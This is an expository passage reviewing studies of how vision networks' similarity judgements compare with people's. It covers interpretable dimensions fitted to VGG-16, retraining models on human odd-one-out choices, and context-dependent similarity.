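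In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for the properties behind the choices of people and networks, to find out where the two differ. They used 4.7 million human judgements about 1,854 objects, and 20 million choices calculated from VGG-16, an older image classifier. They fitted a short list of dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", to each set of choices, and gave every picture a value of zero or more on each dimension. This produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

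Many of the network's dimensions had recognisable human counterparts. Some concerned food or technology, and others were about being round, green or stringy. The best-matched pairs had correlations of up to 0.80 across pictures, and the other pairs had lower ones. Overall, the human and network similarities had a correlation of 0.55. The main difference was that human choices depended mostly on what things are, while the network's depended more on how they look, or on a mixture of the two.

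"Round" and "green" are human concepts too, so the mixtures are better candidates for features that people haven't named. One of the network's dimensions appeared to represent animals, but its value was also high for cages, mesh and some natural objects, and very low for some pictures of animals. Mahner and colleagues had checked the network's dimensions by highlighting the image regions that mattered, generating pictures that maximised a dimension, and altering properties such as colour and background. These tests largely supported the dimensions' names. The researchers discovered the high values for cages only when they compared the animal dimension with the human one, picture by picture.

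The method favours dimensions that people can name, because it was designed to describe each picture with a few positive properties. It also describes the network's choices, and the network need not compute with the same dimensions. Still, the dimensions seem more repeatable than many SAE latents. In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to human judgements, brain recordings and network activations. They restarted it 30 times on each data set, and the reliability of the dimensions was always above 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

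### What retraining on human judgements changes

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, distinguished three kinds of odd-one-out question. Some contrasted broadly different things, some asked for fine distinctions within one category, and some tested the boundary between categories. They compared several vision models' answers with the majority human answer, before and after retraining the models to imitate human choices. Random guessing would match the majority answer 33% of the time.

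| | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

(A model can exceed the agreement among people because individuals often differ from the majority.)

The untrained overlap is therefore strong where the models' tasks required it and weak elsewhere. A classifier has to separate dogs from cats, but it doesn't have to represent dogs as closer to fish than to trucks. One standard classifier, ViT-B, placed lizards near plants and fruit that shared their texture, colour or background. This is a problem for a strong form of the second view, since "animal" is about as natural as any category. But the concept may still have been present, because a probe might well separate animals from everything else in a layer where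 the overall similarities depend mostly on texture.

The retraining procedure suggests that much of the information was indeed there:

1. Muttenthaler and colleagues froze a large vision model and fitted a linear transformation to human odd-one-out choices. This "teacher" then matched 61.7% of new human choices, close to the estimated ceiling of 66.7%.
2. They used the teacher to answer odd-one-out questions about a much larger set of ImageNet photographs, because human judgements covered too few pictures.
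3. They trained other models to reproduce the teacher's similarities.

After retraining, the models' representations of pictures from the same category were closer together, and those of pictures from very different categories were farther apart. ViT-B, for example, now grouped lizards with the other animals. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On the broad questions, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

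The new arrangement often helped with other tasks. When the models had to learn categories from one example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. On a set of photographs that tend to fool classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. So at least some of the structure in human concepts is useful to a network that didn't learn it in its original training. The benefits may not extend to predicting how people learn. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) found that three earlier sets of human-aligned representations did not consistently improve such predictions.

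Human similarity judgements constrain a layer less than concept labels do, because rotating the layer's activations leaves every similarity unchanged. A network could agree with people on every odd-one-out question without having a unit for "animal". A radiologist who needed a unit for bone spurs would still have to find or train one.

Human judgements of similarity also change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) describes a task of picking the odd one out from a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart is like the canoe because both are vehicles, and like the dog because the picture includes a horse. When people saw the three beside a picture of a deer, they chose the canoe.

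A calculation shows how context can do this. Each picture can be described by two numbers, one for animals and one for vehicles, so that the dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (1, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives the cart a similarity of 1 to both the dog and the canoe. If having the deer as context doubles the weight on animals, the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 2, and the canoe becomes the odd one out. Born and colleagues trained a model to choose such weights from the context picture. It predicted human choices up to 15% more accurately than a version that ignored context, and it improved even the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already retrained on human judgements. If people's answers about the same three pictures change with the context, a network that always compares them the same way will sometimes disagree with people,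 however closely its concepts resemble theirs.
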